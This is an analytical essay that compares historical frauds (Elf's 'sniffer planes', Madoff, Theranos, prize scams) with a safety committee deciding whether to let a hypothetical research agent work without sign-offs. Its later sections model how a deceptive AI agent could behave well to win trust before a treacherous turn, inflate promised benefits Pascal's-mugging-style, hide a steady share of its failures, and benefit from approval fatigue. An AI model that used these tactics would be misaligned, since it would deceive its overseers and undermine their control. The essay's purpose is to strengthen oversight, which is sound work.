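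Elf's geologists were sceptical, and two failed wells soon supported their doubts. Elf drilled the first in south-western France in 1977, reaching 4,483 metres and finding nothing. The inventors said that Elf had drilled in the wrong place. The second was in South Africa, where the geologists had opposed drilling at all. It took nearly 600 days, cost 100 million French francs and ended 1,500 metres below the predicted depth of the oil. The inventors said that Elf should have drilled another 200 metres. Elf nevertheless signed the second contract, an example of escalation of commitment, which means investing more in a doubtful course because one has already invested in it.

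France's Court of Auditors later investigated, and the government published the court's report in a white paper, the Premier ministre's *Livre blanc sur l'affaire dite des "avions renifleurs"* (1984). Le Monde (1984) printed the conclusions. The auditors criticised Elf for relying on wells as proof, because drilling was expensive and settled nothing, since a dry well can always have another explanation.

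Test flights over known oil fields had seemed more convincing, because the device produced maps that closely matched Elf's own. But the auditors found that Elf's managers had deliberately given the inventors the company's data on known deposits and old wells. AAPG attributes the leak to a mole inside Elf, but if the auditors are right, the inventors had little need for one.

People who might have objected either did not know about the project or had instructions to help. The managers never informed the boards of Elf-Aquitaine and its state holding company, and the 1976 contract bypassed the government departments that supervised the two companies, with the French president's agreement. The geologists had orders to cooperate with the inventors. The physicists, electronics specialists and computer scientists who joined in June 1978 were there to learn and understand rather than to doubt systematically.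 The auditors accepted that Elf's chairman, Pierre Guillaumat, had acted in good faith and believed that the invention mattered to national defence, but they rejected secrecy as an excuse for the lack of vigilance.

The first outside scientist of high standing, Jules Horowitz, a research director at the French Atomic Energy Commission, joined only in February 1979, after the industry minister proposed it. Bonassoli's favourite demonstration for newcomers was to have the machine display a drawing placed behind a wall. On 24 May, Horowitz asked to see it repeated with a ruler, which he secretly bent into a V. The screen showed a straight ruler. When Elf's staff opened the machine, they found photocopies of the images it had "detected".

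Elf's people had been watching such demonstrations for three years. Horowitz succeeded because he knew something the operator didn't. He didn't need to understand the machine or look inside it, which is encouraging for anyone judging an AI system, whose inner workings are also hard to inspect. The safety committee could include, among the agent's samples, some whose composition only the committee's own chemists know, and check whether the agent's reports match the known composition.

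Estimates of the loss range from $50 million to $250 million, and TIME's *France* (1984) puts Elf's spending at more than $150 million. Le Monde estimated that the affair cost about as much as the company's profit for 1976. Secrecy also delayed any lessons, as the head of the Court of Auditors destroyed the court's copies of the report in 1982 and the public learned of the affair only at the end of 1983.

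### Comparing the four

The table lists five weaknesses that might explain these failures. Some entries are matters of judgement, particularly for Heartland, where the scammers deceived the chief executive, who then misused the bank.

| | Heartland | SEC and Madoff | Walgreens and Theranos | Elf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Partly: board not told of broken limits | Yes: Madoff disclosed little | Yes: consultants kept out of the laboratories | Yes: boards not told |
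| Fear of a rival | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One dominant decider | Yes | No | No | Partly: the chairman, with political backing |
| Evidence supplied by the claimant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignored dissent | No: staff stayed silent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The claimant's control of the evidence is the only weakness that gets an unqualified "yes" in all four cases. Hanes had screenshots of supposed account statements, the SEC had Madoff's records and explanations, Walgreens had the binders and a prototype it could not properly compare, and Elf had maps based on its own data. The other weaknesses seem to matter mainly because they stop people from getting better evidence. Secrecy keeps out those who would ask for it, a rival makes waiting seem risky, and a dominant boss makes asking unpleasant.

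This pattern is suggestive, but it cannot show how often such weaknesses lead to fraud. All four cases are well known because they ended badly. Plenty of honest companies also guard trade secrets, worry about competitors and have forceful chief executives, but they don't become the subject of inspector general reports.

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 proposed deals are fraudulent, and that secrecy combined with pressure from a rival occurs in 80 per cent of the fraudulent deals and 40 per cent of the honest ones. The combination would then occur in 16 fraudulent deals and 392 honest ones, so only about 4 per cent of the deals that had it would be fraudulent, compared with about 0.7 per cent of the deals without it (4 out of 592). Someone who studied only the frauds might mistake the combination for a sure sign, because they would not see the honest deals that also had it. With these invented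 numbers, the combination would be a good reason to check a deal more carefully, but weak grounds for accusing anyone.

Judging how the SEC should have treated the six complaints about Madoff, which look decisive in hindsight, would require knowing how many equally detailed complaints concerned honest firms. The known cases also leave out frauds that nobody discovered and offers that institutions checked and quietly declined.

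Comparing different checks on the same claimant avoids some of these difficulties. The private firms that turned Madoff down reached a better conclusion than the SEC from much the same signs, but they may simply have been cautious and turned down many honest managers too. The ruler test is better evidence. Only a working device could have shown that the ruler was bent, so the inventors had very little room to explain away the failure, as they could with a dry well.

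## How a large promised benefit distorts a decision

Walgreens and Elf both accepted poor evidence because the promised benefit was so large. A large promise can capture people's attention, as in phantom fixation. It can also mislead people who weigh the downsides carefully, because a large enough benefit outweighs almost any downside. Fraud researchers have studied the first effect, and philosophers and statisticians have studied the second.

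### What swindlers promise and what victims remember

American law enforcement agencies used to take over the phone lines of elderly people who were getting many calls from swindlers, answer in their place and record the pitches. The Consumer Fraud Research Group searched 128 full transcripts of these calls for influence tactics and counted 1,103, or between eight and nine per call. The most common was phantom fixation (dangling a prize the victim wants but can't have), with 248 uses, followed by scarcity (making the offer seem rare), with 168, and source credibility (claiming to be from a known, legitimate business), with 121. One con man told the group that his pitch put victims in a haze, and that he tried to sell to them "as soon and as often as I could before the ether wore off".

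These counts measure how often swindlers use each tactic, which may differ from how well it works. They also depend on the mix of calls in the sample, which included lottery and sweepstakes scams, where the pitch is almost entirely about the prize. For investment pitches, which are closer to the research agent's offer, the group lists source credibility first and phantom fixation second. Most of the tactics are also common in lawful selling.

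Some scam victims suspected that something was wrong but treated the payment as a long-odds bet, according to *The psychology of scams* (2009), a set of studies by University of Exeter psychologists for Britain's consumer regulator, the Office of Fair Trading. The psychologists interviewed 30 people and analysed the accounts of the 25 who had lost money. One man did not believe he would receive the £5,800 he had supposedly won, but sent £12 anyway because it was "quite a small risk" by comparison. American research suggests that this attitude is common. In an experiment reported in *Call to claim your prize*, by Wood, Liu and colleagues, 49 per cent of 211 adults showed some willingness to call a number to claim a prize. About 60 per cent of people thought such letters were probably a scam but still saw a possible benefit in replying, according to an article about the research in The Conversation.

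Several of the British victims hid what they were doing. One did not tell her husband because she "didn't want him sticking his oar in". The psychologists suspected that such people half knew the decision was unwise and did not want to hear it from somebody else. A research director who expects the toxicologist to object to the agent's offer has a similar reason to leave her out of the meeting.

The Office of Fair Trading research also included two rounds of questionnaires, with 219 usable replies. In both rounds, people who had fallen for a scam, or nearly had, reported putting more mental effort into the offer than other people did, probably in part because many of the others had thrown the letter away after a glance. Even so, a committee can't treat hours of study as a safeguard, particularly if it spends them all on the agent's plan. The questionnaires don't specifically support phantom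 fixation, because victims scored higher than non-victims on nearly every kind of error the psychologists measured, and no single kind stood out.

### Does a bigger prize attract more people?

The Exeter psychologists posted 10,000 imitation prize-draw letters to test the effect of a prize directly. Half went to members of the public and half to people on a commercial list of postal lottery players. Each of the eight versions combined a very large or a moderate prize, an official or a plain appearance, and wording that did or did not play on the reader's emotions.

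All the recipients got the same questionnaire about their reactions to the fake prize letter. Half saw a covering letter about the research as soon as they opened the envelope, and the psychologists called their answers "cold". The other half saw the prize letter first and found the explanation only if they were interested enough to open it. Their answers were called "hot" because at least some of them would have believed the offer at first.

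The size of the prize made little difference. On a scale from 0 to 10, cold readers' intention to respond averaged 1.35 for the large prize and 1.06 for the moderate one, and most of the gap came from people who had answered a scam before. Among hot readers, whose answers the psychologists considered more realistic, prize size had no overall effect. Having answered a scam before mattered far more. Hot readers who had done so averaged 3.00, compared with 1.09 for the rest.

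This is some evidence against the theory that huge prizes cloud people's judgement, although the experiment was not a very sensitive test of it. Only 947 people sent back usable questionnaires, nobody risked any money, and even the hot readers knew the letter was fake by the time they answered. Most scores were also close to zero, which would have made any effect hard to detect.

An American experiment had a similar result, however. In *Why Comply?*, Wood (2024) showed 299 people a letter that promised either $50,000 or $500,000. The larger sum had no detectable effect on their intention to reply, but a $100 "activation fee" reduced it. Some participants thought there was no harm in calling to find out more, and Wood concludes that people overestimate their ability to do this without losing money. A committee that agrees to "just a trial" may similarly overestimate its ability to stop in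 time.

The promise of a prize seems to matter, even if its exact size does not. In *A Laboratory Demonstration of the Fraudulent Telemarketers' 1-in-5 Prize Tactic*, Pratkanis and Horvitz (2002) misled people in two experiments into believing they had won something valuable, then made a request. Compliance rose fivefold, and everyone complied in the conditions most like real telemarketing fraud. The researchers discuss phantom fixation as one of several possible explanations.

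The evidence supports only a modest version of phantom fixation. People who believe a prize is within reach will do things they would otherwise refuse, but making a large prize ten times larger seems to add little, perhaps because $50,000 is already enough to set people daydreaming.

### Offers that seem too generous

A more generous offer can also put people off. Scientific American's *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem 'Too Good to Be True'* describes an experiment in which nearly 40 per cent of participants ate a free cookie, but only about 20 per cent did when the offer also included $2. People typically imagined that someone had done something disgusting to the cookie. The researchers call such imagined drawbacks "phantom costs" and found the same reaction to extremely high wages and very cheap flights.

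The suspicion faded when people heard a reason for the generosity, even an unattractive one. Participants were more willing to take the cheap flight after learning that the seats were uncomfortable. This may be why Maurer's swindlers explained so carefully where the easy money came from. The research agent's story about instruments that sit idle every night could have the same effect on the committee, whether or not the idle nights add up to a year.

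Many people need little reassurance. In a survey of nearly 2,400 Americans aged 40 and over, more than 40 per cent found an annual return of 110 per cent appealing (*Can you spot financial fraud?*, InvestmentNews, 2013).

People may also be less suspicious of machines. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, asked 664 people to imagine that a human or one of five robots was offering them a parking space, sometimes with $10 for taking it. The $10 made people more suspicious and less likely to accept. But they suspected hidden motives and risks less when the offer came from a robot than when it came from a human, and least when it came from one of the four robots that looked least human. The participants only read a short scenario and looked at a picture, so this is weak evidence about how a safety committee would react to an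 offer from an agent it has worked with for months. If the result carries over, people will be less suspicious of an over-generous offer from an AI system than of the same offer from a salesman.

### Pascal's mugging

Most people who read a prize letter don't calculate anything. A safety committee might, and then the size of the benefit goes straight into the sum. The usual method is to work out the expected value of each option, which means multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, shows how a swindler could exploit someone who follows this method consistently. (He credits the name to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had posed the problem on a blog two years earlier.)

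In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring him ten times as much the next day. Pascal refuses and, when asked, puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, which would be a good bet at those odds. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

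The mugger now claims to have magical powers and asks instead how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger waits for this answer before offering 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. The expected return is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶, or 100 happy days, and Pascal values his 10 livres at one happy day, so he hands over the wallet.

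Pascal at first protected himself by trusting bigger promises less. He lost that protection when he accepted a single probability p for every promise the mugger might make. Any payoff larger than the price divided by p then makes the deal look worthwhile, and the mugger can easily promise that much.

The research agent could get the same result with a more ordinary question. Suppose it asks the director whether there is at least a 1 per cent chance that working without sign-offs would let it transform the company's research. Saying no would seem narrow-minded. But if the agent then values the transformation at $50 billion, the director has apparently agreed to an expected benefit of at least $500 million.

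Bostrom's Pascal also sets no upper limit on how much extra happy days can be worth to him. Such a limit would stop the mugger, but it would not help against everyday exaggeration, where the claimed payoff is far below the limit.

### How far to discount a large claim

Pascal's first response, to believe a promise less the larger it is, can become a rule. If the probability that a promise will be kept falls in proportion to its size, doubling the promise leaves its expected value unchanged. If the probability falls faster, a larger promise is worth less than a smaller one. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes a proportional rule, which limits how much a mugger can take.

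A listener can also discount a large promise too steeply. In a story by Yudkowsky, quoted in *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence*, the mugger offers evidence of his powers, and his listener replies that it is not enough. If the listener's disbelief always grows with the size of the claim, and no evidence can overcome it, nobody could persuade this listener of a very large benefit, even a real one.

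A better rule would leave room for evidence. *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, from the charity evaluator GiveWell, offers such a rule as a solution to Pascal's mugging. It combines a rough estimate with what one would have expected beforehand, and gives the estimate less weight the less reliable it is.

A simple version works as follows. Suppose that past proposals for speeding up the company's projects made no difference on average, and that their true effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of t weeks. A new claim of c weeks consists of the true benefit plus an error. The standard deviation of the error is k times c, so bigger claims are less reliable in proportion to their size. If both the benefits and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best estimate is an average of zero and c, with each weighted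 by how precise it is:

expected benefit = c × t² / (t² + k²c²).

The table uses t = 10 weeks. It compares a shaky claim, whose error is half the size of the claim (k = 0.5), with a well-tested one, whose error is a tenth of the claim's size (k = 0.1).

| Claimed saving | Expected saving if k = 0.5 | Expected saving if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 8.0 weeks | 9.9 weeks |
| 20 weeks | 10.0 weeks | 19.2 weeks |
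| 52 weeks | 6.7 weeks | 40.9 weeks |
| 100 weeks | 3.8 weeks | 50.0 weeks |

With shaky evidence, the expected saving peaks at 10 weeks, when the agent claims 20, and falls for larger claims, so a promise to save a year is worth less than a promise to save 20 weeks. But if an outside laboratory repeated the agent's time trials and cut the error to a tenth of its current size, the promised year would be worth about 41 weeks. Under this rule, the agent gains much more from better evidence than from a bigger promise.

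The expected saving falls for large claims only because the model assumes that the error grows with the claim. If every claim had the same error, a bigger promise would always mean a bigger expected saving. Calculating the error's size from the claim is also a shortcut, and a fuller model would describe how people and AI systems arrive at their claims. The bell curve makes a true saving of a year almost impossible, since it is more than five standard deviations from zero. If a few ideas really do save years, the formula discounts them too heavily. But it discounts too little when whoever makes the claim wants something, because it treats errors as equally likely to be too high or too low. A company could estimate t and k from its own records of what people promised and what they delivered, but many companies probably don't keep such records.

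A large estimate can be credible without showing that a proposed action would produce the promised benefit. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger returns with published estimates that around ten quadrillion people could live in the future. Pascal looks up the sources and finds the assumptions reasonable, but they don't show that giving the mugger money would help any of those people. Similarly, the agent might have excellent figures on how many patients would benefit from getting the drug a year sooner. The committee could check every figure and learn nothing about whether ending sign-offs would save a year.

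### Why the best-looking proposal disappoints

When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to turn out worse than predicted, even if the estimates are unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate happens to be too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in their 2006 paper, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

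Suppose the agent compares ten ways of reorganising the laboratory, each of which would actually save four weeks. Its estimates are unbiased and independent, with a standard error of eight weeks. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, so the proposal with that estimate will appear to save about 16 weeks. With 100 proposals, the highest estimate will be about 24 weeks. Even if the agent reported its estimates truthfully, the committee would be badly misled, particularly if it saw only the highest one.

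Ten equally good proposals are an extreme case. If some are better than others, part of the winner's lead will be real. But the least tested ideas have the noisiest estimates, so they are more likely to rank first by luck. This matters for AI agents because they can produce and score hundreds of proposals overnight. The committee could ask how many proposals the agent considered and have someone estimate the winner's benefit again from fresh data. The new estimate would not have the same upward bias, since nobody selected it for being high.

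### How the promised benefit lowers the bar for safety

Suppose that ending sign-offs produces a benefit B if the agent is safe and a loss L if it is not, while keeping them produces neither. If p is the probability that the agent is safe, the expected value of approval is pB − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only if

p > L / (L + B).

When L is 99 and B is 1, the committee should approve only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that the agent is safe. If L stays at 99 and B rises to 99, anything over 50 per cent is enough. At the same L, a committee that is 90 per cent sure should refuse if B is 10 and approve if B is 12.

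This is reasonable in principle, but if the committee takes its figure for B from the agent, the agent can lower the bar by promising more, without giving any new evidence that it is safe. Pascal's mugging is the extreme case, in which B is so large that the bar falls almost to zero.

Discounting the claim makes a considerable difference. Suppose the committee judges that an unsafe agent would do damage equivalent to 99 weeks of delay.

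| How the committee values the promised year | B | Required probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| At face value | 52 weeks | 66% |
| Discounted, with shaky evidence | 6.7 weeks | 94% |
| Discounted, after outside tests | 40.9 weeks | 71% |

A committee that was 80 per cent sure the agent was safe would approve if it accepted the agent's claim, refuse if it discounted the claim, and approve if outside tests then supported the claim.

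B should also be limited to the benefit that the permission itself adds. If a scientist on the night shift could approve experiments as they came up, saving 40 of the 52 weeks, then ending sign-offs would save at most another 12. The bar would then be 89 per cent, even if the committee believed everything the agent promised. The agent leaves out this alternative if it compares full autonomy only with the present arrangement.

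The possible loss may also grow with the benefit. A permission broad enough to save a year probably allows more damage than one that saves a week, and if L grows in proportion to B, the bar stays the same. The Office of Fair Trading research recommends that people respond to unsolicited offers by asking "How much could I lose here?" instead of asking what they might gain. The committee needs its own answer to that question, and it can also make L smaller, for example by granting autonomy in limited, reversible steps.

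Someone who opposes the agent could use the same formula against it by claiming a larger loss. With B at 99, increasing the claimed loss from 99 to 9,801 raises the bar from 50 to 99 per cent. The committee therefore has to ask for evidence about dangers as well as benefits, although it has good reason to be more cautious about an irreversible loss.

The order in which the committee makes these estimates matters too. It can estimate p from the agent's record and outside tests before it hears what the permission is supposed to be worth, because the value of an earlier drug has no bearing on whether the agent might make something toxic. But it should estimate the probability that the agent will deliver only after it knows exactly what the agent is promising, or it will repeat Pascal's mistake. The director has already heard about the year, so somebody who hasn't should probably estimate p.

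## How small successes buy trust for a large request

The agent has proposed experiments for months, and if nearly all of them went well, the committee will count that as evidence that the agent is safe. Swindlers rely on the same reasoning when they arrange for a small investment to succeed, so that the victim will expect a much larger one to succeed too.

### Frauds that pay out first

A Ponzi scheme such as Madoff's can pay investors for a long time without earning anything. Suppose an organiser promises 10 per cent a month, takes £10,000 from each of ten people and invests none of it. He can pay everyone £1,000 a month for ten months out of their own money, even if nobody else joins. By then each investor has received ten punctual payments and has probably told friends about them, but investors can't tell from the payments whether an investment exists.

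Cryptocurrency frauds like the one that caught Heartland's chief executive use a similar method. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which draws on interviews with scam workers and victims, describes early "small wins" on a fake trading platform, often with real withdrawals. A successful withdrawal shows only that the operators release small sums, though trying one before putting in more money is sensible. Victims who later try to withdraw more meet invented fees, frozen accounts or "system errors".

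*Understanding victims of financial crime* (Harvey, Kerr and colleagues, 2014), a study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes three ways in which fraudsters hand money back. Some returned the first payment at once, blamed a banking error and asked the victim to send it again. Others returned the original sum, said the investment had done less well than expected, and called a few weeks later with a new offer. Still others returned the money with a profit. One woman got her full payment back after two weeks, plus £2,500. A couple of months later she contacted the fraudsters herself, invested the same amount again and recruited a friend.

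Some of these victims had suspected fraud, but getting their money back made them doubt their own judgement and feel bad for having been suspicious. A small success can therefore increase trust and also make the victim more likely to ignore the next doubt.

One of the study's cases, Kenneth, was a 70-year-old retired academic with £300,000 in savings. A "broker" suggested he put $1,000 into an oil well, and Kenneth offered $3,000, about 1 per cent of his savings, because it was "a pittance" compared with what he had. When the share price fell, the broker's manager told him he had made money anyway, through short-selling (betting on a fall in price). The manager then offered him shares in a gold mine for about 3 per cent of his savings, and Kenneth agreed because he had "no reason to doubt this man". He lost about £150,000 over more than three years.

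Kenneth apparently had only the manager's word for his first profit, whereas the woman had real money in her account. The laboratory committee's evidence is like Kenneth's if the agent chose the weekend's experiments and wrote the only report on them. If an outside chemist repeated the experiments and got the same results, the evidence is better, like the woman's. Even then, the committee couldn't be sure it could trust the agent, because the woman's money was real and she was still dealing with fraudsters.

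### When an enemy should wait

An economic model in Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) explains why someone who means harm may behave well for a long time. In the model, a decision-maker depends on an adviser without knowing the adviser's motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. They interact over repeated rounds, some more important than others. In each round, the adviser reports what he knows, the decision-maker acts on the report, and the outcome shows whether the report was true.

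An enemy would also claim to be a friend, so the adviser can become credible only by being repeatedly useful. While little is at stake, an enemy will be as useful as a friend, because a lie would gain him little and lose him his later influence. When a round is important enough, he lies and exploits the trust he has built.

A simplified condition shows when that happens. Suppose that an enemy gains sₜ by betraying in round t, after which nobody trusts him again, and that the relationship has a chance q of surviving from each round to the next. If he cares about nothing else, he should betray in round t only if

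sₜ ≥ qᵏ × sₜ₊ₖ for every later round t + k.

In other words, he betrays as soon as he can't expect to gain more by waiting for a later round, which may never come. The table shows five rounds with q = 0.9.

| Round | Gain from betraying now | Value of waiting for round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 72.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 81.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 100 | none |

This enemy tells the truth four times and betrays in the fifth round. He would betray in round 4 instead if the last round were worth only 8, because waiting would then be worth 7.2, or if he thought he had only a 5 per cent chance of reaching round 5. So an overseer who promises full autonomy after 100 clean experiments gives a deceptive agent a strong reason to complete them. This makes good behaviour more likely, but also makes it weaker evidence that the agent is honest.

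The condition leaves out the decision-maker's response. A sensible decision-maker would expect betrayal in the last round and withdraw his trust beforehand, so in fuller models the enemy behaves less predictably. In Morris's (1997) summary of results from Sobel and later researchers, a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through an example in which both sides think ahead. A board fills the same post five times. It can hire a dull candidate, who always produces 0.5, or a brilliant one, who produces 1 if he serves the board and 0 if he follows his own agenda. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the brilliant candidate is loyal. For a single term it would hire the dull one, because the brilliant one's expected output is a third, which is less than 0.5.

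With five terms, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning) in which the board hires the brilliant candidate for the first four. Even a disloyal candidate behaves well for the first three terms because he values the post. In the fourth, he betrays the board with probability one half. If the board hires him again for the fifth, he is certain to betray it then.

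During the first three terms, the board correctly keeps its estimate of the chance that he is loyal at one in three, since a loyal and a disloyal candidate would behave identically. The estimate rises to one in two only if he behaves well in the fourth term. The board still gains by hiring him, because its expected total over the five terms is about 4.2, compared with 2.5 if it hires the dull candidate every time.

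So an overseer can benefit from good behaviour even when it isn't evidence of loyalty. The board can accept this arrangement because the worst the candidate can do is waste one term. But a research agent that controls the chemical stores could do enough damage in one night to outweigh the benefit of its earlier work.

In AI, this idea is best known as the "treacherous turn", a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described an AI that cooperates while it is weak, because its makers could still shut it down or change it, and turns on them once it is strong enough that they can't. Sobel's enemy instead waits for a round that is valuable enough. A large grant of autonomy could give an AI system both the strength and the valuable opportunity at once.

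### What a hundred successes show

How much a good record should reassure the committee depends on what an untrustworthy agent would have done in the same circumstances. Suppose the committee starts with a 10 per cent chance that the agent is untrustworthy, and that a trustworthy agent succeeds on 99 per cent of tasks. The agent then succeeds 100 times in a row. If an untrustworthy agent succeeds on a share u of such tasks, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

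chance that it is untrustworthy = 0.1 × u¹⁰⁰ / (0.1 × u¹⁰⁰ + 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| How often an untrustworthy agent slips on these tasks | Chance that the agent is untrustworthy after 100 successes |
|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 0.2% |
| 2% of the time | 3.9% |
| 1% of the time | 10% |
| Never | 23% |

If untrustworthy agents are careless, 100 straight successes are nearly conclusive evidence that an agent is trustworthy. If they slip exactly as often as trustworthy ones, the committee learns nothing about trustworthiness from a run of any length. If an untrustworthy agent never slips while the stakes are low, the run is evidence against trustworthiness, because such an agent is certain to achieve 100 straight successes, while a trustworthy one has only about a 37 per cent chance.

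The committee shouldn't take the last row as a reason to suspect every flawless agent, because that result depends on knowing that trustworthy agents slip exactly 1 per cent of the time. After 1,000 straight successes, the same formula would make the agent almost certainly untrustworthy, which is absurd. It would be more sensible to conclude that trustworthy agents slip less often than the committee had assumed, and the estimate would then return to about 10 per cent. It is safer to conclude that a record is informative only about conditions in which a bad actor would have behaved differently.

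Even without any deception, 100 successes prove less than they seem to. An agent that fails 3 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. If it then ran 2,000 experiments a year without sign-offs, it would fail about 60 times a year, assuming the new experiments were no harder than the old ones.

The committee can learn more about an agent from a few well-chosen tests than from a long routine record. Suppose each test gives the agent an apparent chance to exceed its limits unobserved. If an untrustworthy agent would take that chance half the time and a trustworthy agent would pass 99 per cent of the tests, five passes cut the probability that the agent is untrustworthy from 10 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. This works only if the agent can't recognise the tests. An untrustworthy agent that always recognised them would pass every time, so the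 committee would learn nothing from the results.

All these figures assume that the committee sees every slip. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, examine what happens when it doesn't. In their model, a seller has a public honesty score. The score counts every time he admits that an item is faulty, but it counts a lie only when somebody detects it. If the seller admits a share h of the faults, and buyers detect a share g of his lies, the updating rule makes the score settle around

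h / (h + g × (1 − h)).

Suppose the research agent hides half of its failed experiments and the committee discovers one in five of those. The agent's honesty score would be about 83 per cent, although it reports only 50 per cent of its failures. A committee that knows what share of hidden failures it discovers can work backwards from the score to the true rate. Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that a seller gains nothing from managing his reputation when this share is known. A committee could estimate it by planting some errors and counting how many its reviewers find.

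In the model, when the score adjusts slowly, the seller does best by keeping its credibility at one steady level, lying often enough to profit but rarely enough to keep buyers. Repeatedly building up a reputation and then exploiting it is profitable only in special conditions, such as seasonal demand. Overseers who watch only for a dramatic betrayal could miss an agent that misreports a little all the time.

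### How trust in AI systems grows

The figures quoted earlier show that experienced users of Claude Code give it full automatic approval about twice as often as new users. The longest sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's study. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic interpreted the gradual shift to automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust", according to the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

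Trust may not explain the whole shift. Claude Code at that time required users to approve each action by default, so some may have been adjusting it to their preferences. Users dissatisfied with the agent may also have quit before reaching 750 sessions, which would leave more satisfied users in the figures.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9 per cent of the time compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They do so when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and step in, which can be a reasonable use of experience.

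Evidence from people who approve actions one by one is less encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, though most of the prompts are probably harmless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, so they look harder at some decisions than at others. But by June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

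Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and once in each session replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in the session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more earlier prompts. Refusals fell even though nobody had designed the harmless prompts to win the testers' trust.

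The experiment can't show whether the testers had come to trust the agent or were just tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was replacing human approval with an automated check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, a deceptive agent would benefit from waiting in either case.

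Reviewers who approve nearly everything and miss about six in seven dangerous commands will produce an almost clean log whether the agent is good or bad. A committee reading that log could therefore mistake a thousand approved actions for a thousand successes.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested trust-building more directly in a week-long experiment. Each volunteer texted both an AI system and a human, believing both were people. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers agreed when the AI system asked, compared with four when the human did.

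The volunteers sent the AI system 70 to 80 per cent of their messages and rated it significantly higher for emotional trust. The difference in how reliable they found the two partners was less clear (p = 0.076). One volunteer called the AI partner "a very good listener". The AI system therefore seems to have won trust mainly through attention and warmth, without any record of successes. A safety committee that has worked with a pleasant agent for months could trust it for the same reason, but pleasantness is even weaker evidence of safety than a run of easy experiments.

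The experiment doesn't show how much the week of conversation contributed, because nobody received the request on the first day. The requests also differed, because the AI system recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training and may have been less persuasive than professional scammers. But the AI system ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models.

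Fraudsters also spend most of their labour on winning trust. In one scam operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building, then passed victims to senior colleagues who made the large request. Once software can do this work, a long friendly history is no longer a sign that somebody has put much effort into it.

### When earned trust is deserved

Most trust that people earn through good work is probably deserved. Employers promote staff on their records, banks lend more to customers who have repaid small loans, and few of these people were waiting for a chance to cheat. The committee starts by assuming that nine in ten agents are trustworthy. If it gave no credit for good work, it would lose the benefits those nine could bring.

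Theory and experiments also support starting with small stakes. Sobel's model offers a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) describes work by Andreoni and Samuelson on a two-round game in which each player can cooperate or betray. The theory predicted that players would do best if the first round had the smaller stakes, and their experiments supported this. In a later experiment, participants could set the stakes themselves and chose to start small.

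In Atakan and colleagues' model, starting small makes the early rounds safer but doesn't make the last one safe. One party may have a hidden bias, and the stakes grow by a fixed multiple each round. The greater the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the first round and the faster the growth. With four rounds and a multiple of four, the rounds carry about 1, 5, 19 and 75 per cent of the total stakes. A biased party has a reason to behave in the early rounds, because it would lose the later ones if it misbehaved. That reason is gone in the last round, when three quarters of the total is at stake.

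Whether a record justifies a grant therefore depends on how sure the committee needs to be. In the earlier example, it needed to be 66 per cent sure of the agent's safety if it took the promised year at face value, and 94 per cent sure if it discounted the promise. Suppose an agent is safe exactly when it is trustworthy. An agent with a 23 per cent chance of being untrustworthy would then meet the first requirement but not the second. An agent whose 100 successes were informative would have a 0.2 per cent chance of being untrustworthy, and would meet both.

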